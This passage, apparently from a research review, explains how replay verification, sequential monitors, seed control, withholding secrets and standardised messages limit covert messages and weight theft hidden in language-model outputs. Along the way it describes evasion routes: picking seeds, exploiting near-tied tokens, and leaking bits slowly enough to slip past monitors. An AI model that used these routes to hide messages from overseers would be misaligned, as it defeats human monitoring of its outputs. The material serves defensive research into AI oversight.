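3. For each token, it uses the seed to work out which token the model should have produced, and scores how plausible the actual token is.
4. A security team investigates if too many tokens look implausible.

The third step is typically three to ten times as fast as writing the answer, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all the tokens in parallel instead of generating them one by one. The verifier can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden content, a sample of 460 will include at least one of them 99% of the time. But the attacker must not be able to predict the sample, or they will put hidden content only in the answers that won't be checked.

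In a selection-only design, the verifier would have to check all N candidates as well as the selector's scores. If it checked only the sentence that was sent, a dishonest sender could fill the rest of the list with poor sentences so that the selector would pick the sender's preferred one.

### Why a replay doesn't match exactly

Computers round the results of their calculations, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The chips that run language models add numbers in different orders, depending partly on how many requests they are handling at once. The resulting differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

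In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this noise left about 2% of tokens undetermined even with a fixed seed. A verifier has to accept more than one token at those points, so a dishonest sender can choose between them. If two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions, the sender can hide at most about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token answer.

Rinberg and colleagues measured the remaining leak with four open models, using 500 real chat prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification limited the leak to less than 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise send. A theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The false-positive rate is less clear, because it is 1% in the paper's abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions.

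A selector adds another source of near-ties, since rounding can also decide between two candidates with almost equal scores. If the verifier has to accept both, the selector can again hide up to one bit in that message. Rinberg and colleagues suggest breaking near-ties between tokens with a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, and designers could do the same for candidates. The only remaining doubt would be whether two scores are close enough to count as tied.

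Engineers can also remove the noise at its source. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025 by making the order of the calculations independent of the number of requests. It reports that the model Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but that the system handled about 61.5% less text in the same time. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking it by recomputing it in a fixed way before releasing any tokens. Most of the extra computation then goes to the requests that need exact repetition.

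In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) built an engine with a machine-checked proof that the same prompt and random state give the same results, whatever else the server is doing. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched bit for bit. Two widely used engines already offer modes meant to be repeatable, but every version of these modes that Qin and colleagues tried with the model Gemma3-4B produced some mismatches. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as the repeatable modes of vLLM, one of these two engines, but more slowly than the ordinary modes of both.

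### Adding up small discrepancies

As long as some noise remains, a verifier has to decide how many mismatches to accept. *DiFR* (2025), whose method is closely related to the one Rinberg and colleagues use, recommends batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for reliably detecting a wrongly configured model from its tokens alone. At 25 tokens per sentence, each batch would contain 200 to 400 one-sentence messages, and the verdict would apply to the whole batch rather than to any particular message.

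Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a monitor that can give a verdict after any response. Even on honest servers, 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match the replay across four models, and 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one mismatch. The monitor therefore takes into account how close the two leading tokens were, because noise easily explains a mismatch between near-ties but rarely explains one between tokens that were far apart.

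The monitor keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at 1. Suppose 10% of honest responses contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor might multiply its total by 5.5 after each response that has one and by 0.5 after each response that doesn't. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. If half of a dishonest server's responses contain such a mismatch, the total typically passes 200 after about eleven responses.

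The alarm goes off when the total reaches 200. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that a total like this one, which starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average, has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest mismatch rate, so the lifetime risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and hardware stay similar to those used to estimate the mismatch rate.

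In the tests, the monitor caught every sender that couldn't see the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. When the sender knew the seed, the monitor missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token through all 250 responses. The fastest of these ran at about 0.03 bits per token, or about 2,100 bits over the roughly 70,000 tokens in those responses. That rate is far too slow for stealing a model, but the total is more than enough for a password or the size of a bid.

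Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the scoring rule from the 2025 paper as an alarm that goes off at the first token rated "dangerous". It flagged nearly every honest server within 250 responses. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine the scores, so this is a problem with acting on a single token's score, not with replay itself.

### Who chooses the seed

A perfect replay shows only that the sentence follows from the seed, so a sender that can choose the seed can still choose the sentence. Trying 1,000 seeds gives it up to 1,000 different winning sentences, all of which would pass the check, so the limit on hidden information rises from zero to almost 10 bits. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that a seed chosen by the sender can carry a message of up to 32 bits in otherwise ordinary text.

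Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted program to generate each seed and tie it to a particular request. The system must limit and log retries so that the sender can't keep restarting until it gets a result it can use. The tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues give another reason to keep the seed away from the part of the system that picks the tokens, at least until that part has committed to its pick.

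### A code inside the scoring rule

Replay detects a sender that departs from its own program, but not a code that the selector learned in training, because the verifier's copy learned the same code. Rinberg and colleagues note a similar limit in their system, which offers no protection if the model is meant to reveal the secret.

The log is still useful because it records what the selector knew when it made each choice. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, proved that an overseer generally can't tell from messages alone how much private information they carry, even if the overseer knows their exact probabilities for every version of the task. The overseer also needs a trusted record of the private facts behind each message.

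A verifier with a copy of the selector can also change one of those facts. The verifier takes a logged list of candidates, changes "supervisor in" to "supervisor out" in the selector's input, and runs the selector again with the same seed. If the pick changes, the choice depends on whether the supervisor is in. This test works even if a shared key makes the messages look random, as long as the verifier's copy includes the key.

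But the overseer has to think of the right fact to change, and the selector may infer the supervisor's absence from something else in its input, such as an unanswered phone. A change in the pick also isn't always a sign of a code, since the worker may need a reminder to lock up when the supervisor is out.

### A selector that doesn't know the secret

If the task doesn't require a fact, the designer can simply keep it from the selector. Let V be everything that the frozen model and the selector see. The system computes the message from V and some independent random numbers, so the message can't tell the receiver more about the secret than V does:

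I(S; M) ≤ I(S; V)

If V is independent of the secret, the receiver can learn nothing about the secret from the message, whatever code the two might have learned. The selector can still send the best of twenty candidates, so it keeps the full quality gain of 1.87 standard deviations unless knowing the secret would have helped it judge the sentences. Randomising can't match this, because it removes useful choices along with harmful ones.

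*Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that giving such choices to a trusted source that hadn't seen the secret reduced hidden information from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision, with a task accuracy of 96%.

The hard part is ensuring that V is unrelated to the secret. A selector that can't see the supervisor but can see whether the office lights are on may still reveal most of the secret. If an agent that knows the secret writes the description that the frozen model works from, that agent can choose among several accurate descriptions and hide the message in that choice instead. A fixed program that copies the box's location from a stock database has no such choice.

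Off-belief learning applied a similar idea to the receiver, training it as if the sender's past choices had ignored private information. Here the sender's choices actually ignore that information, so the protection also holds against receivers not trained this way.

### Choosing among encryptions

Cryptographers have faced a version of this problem for decades. Secure encryption usually mixes in fresh random numbers, so the same text and key can produce a huge number of different encrypted messages, called ciphertexts, which all decrypt to the same text. The encryption program should produce one of these at random. In an algorithm-substitution attack, an attacker replaces that program with one that picks ciphertexts to leak information, such as part of the key, to an outsider. A selector can pick sentences to leak information in the same way.

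Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, proved that these attacks are a form of steganography. A reliable and undetectable attack on an encryption program exists exactly when the program's ciphertexts can carry hidden messages securely and reliably. They trace the connection back to Simmons's prisoners' problem, which grew out of concerns about such attacks during work on the SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union in the late 1970s.

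They also extended the result beyond encryption to any program whose outputs are unpredictable enough. Assuming that standard cryptography is secure, such a program can undetectably leak a secret through its choice of output. If an attack has to work without details of the particular program, the number of bits it can hide in each ciphertext grows at most logarithmically with the key's length.

A program that always gives the same output for the same input can't hide a message in its choice of output, because anyone who runs the honest version can spot the difference. Digital signatures have the same protection if each document has exactly one valid signature. A dishonest signing program must then produce either that signature or an invalid one, which anybody can detect.

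Perry and colleagues describe two corresponding measures that a censoring government could take. It could require encryption that allows only one valid ciphertext for each text. Or it could leave the encryption random but put an intermediary between sender and receiver. The intermediary has the key, decrypts each message, and re-encrypts the text with fresh random numbers. The receiver gets the same text, but in a random valid ciphertext that retains nothing of the sender's choice.

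This is the completely random draw from the start of the section, but here it doesn't reduce quality, because no reader prefers one ciphertext to another.

### When two sentences count as the same

The remedy works for ciphertexts because two ciphertexts are interchangeable if they decrypt to the same text, and a computer can check this with certainty. Sentences have no such test. "There's a westerly breeze" implies a light wind and "The wind is from the west" does not, which matters to a sailor. Whether a difference matters depends on what the reader is going to do, so a paraphraser has to guess, unlike an intermediary that re-encrypts a message.

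Sentences also differ in ways that people value, such as clarity and tact. A selector exists because some candidates are better than others, so choosing at random would lower the quality of the output even with a perfect list of equivalents.

If the receiver has a narrow job, however, designers can define two messages as equivalent if the receiver should do the same thing after reading either one. Pandey and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that read made-up incident reports and wrote a short message to send each one to the right team. The message gave the type of fault, its severity and a short summary. A fixed program read the type and severity and chose one of sixteen routes. The reports also contained administrative details that the program didn't need, and the researchers treated one bit of these as the secret.

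They found that a choice among the model's own ordinary replies could reveal this bit every time, with almost no loss of routing accuracy. Monitoring the messages gave only partial protection. General-purpose monitors did no better than chance, and even a monitor that knew the selection rule had an AUC of only 64.5% on single messages, though this rose to 97.2% when it combined sixteen. When another sender kept the usual mix of messages for each route, all monitors that lacked the secret performed close to chance.

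Pandey and colleagues then used a program to replace each message with a fixed string for the route that message would lead to, or with "REJECT" if there was no valid route. This reduced the information that the original code conveyed about the secret from 1 bit to about 0.0006 bits. The routing program made the same decision as before in all 57,344 comparisons.

The protection extends beyond that one code. If every report goes to the correct route, the standard message depends only on the route, so it can't reveal anything else about the report. Only routing mistakes make a hidden message possible. Pandey and colleagues proved that, when the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for each route, the message can reveal at most twice the error rate, in bits, to someone who knows the correct route. With errors in 1.4% of cases, the limit is 0.028 bits, even if the sender and receiver share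 a key. To reveal more, a sender would have to send more reports to the wrong team.

The standard messages leave out the summary, which the routing program never used. If the team that fixes the fault needs to read the summary, the designers have to decide which summaries count as the same, and every difference they keep leaves the selector a choice.
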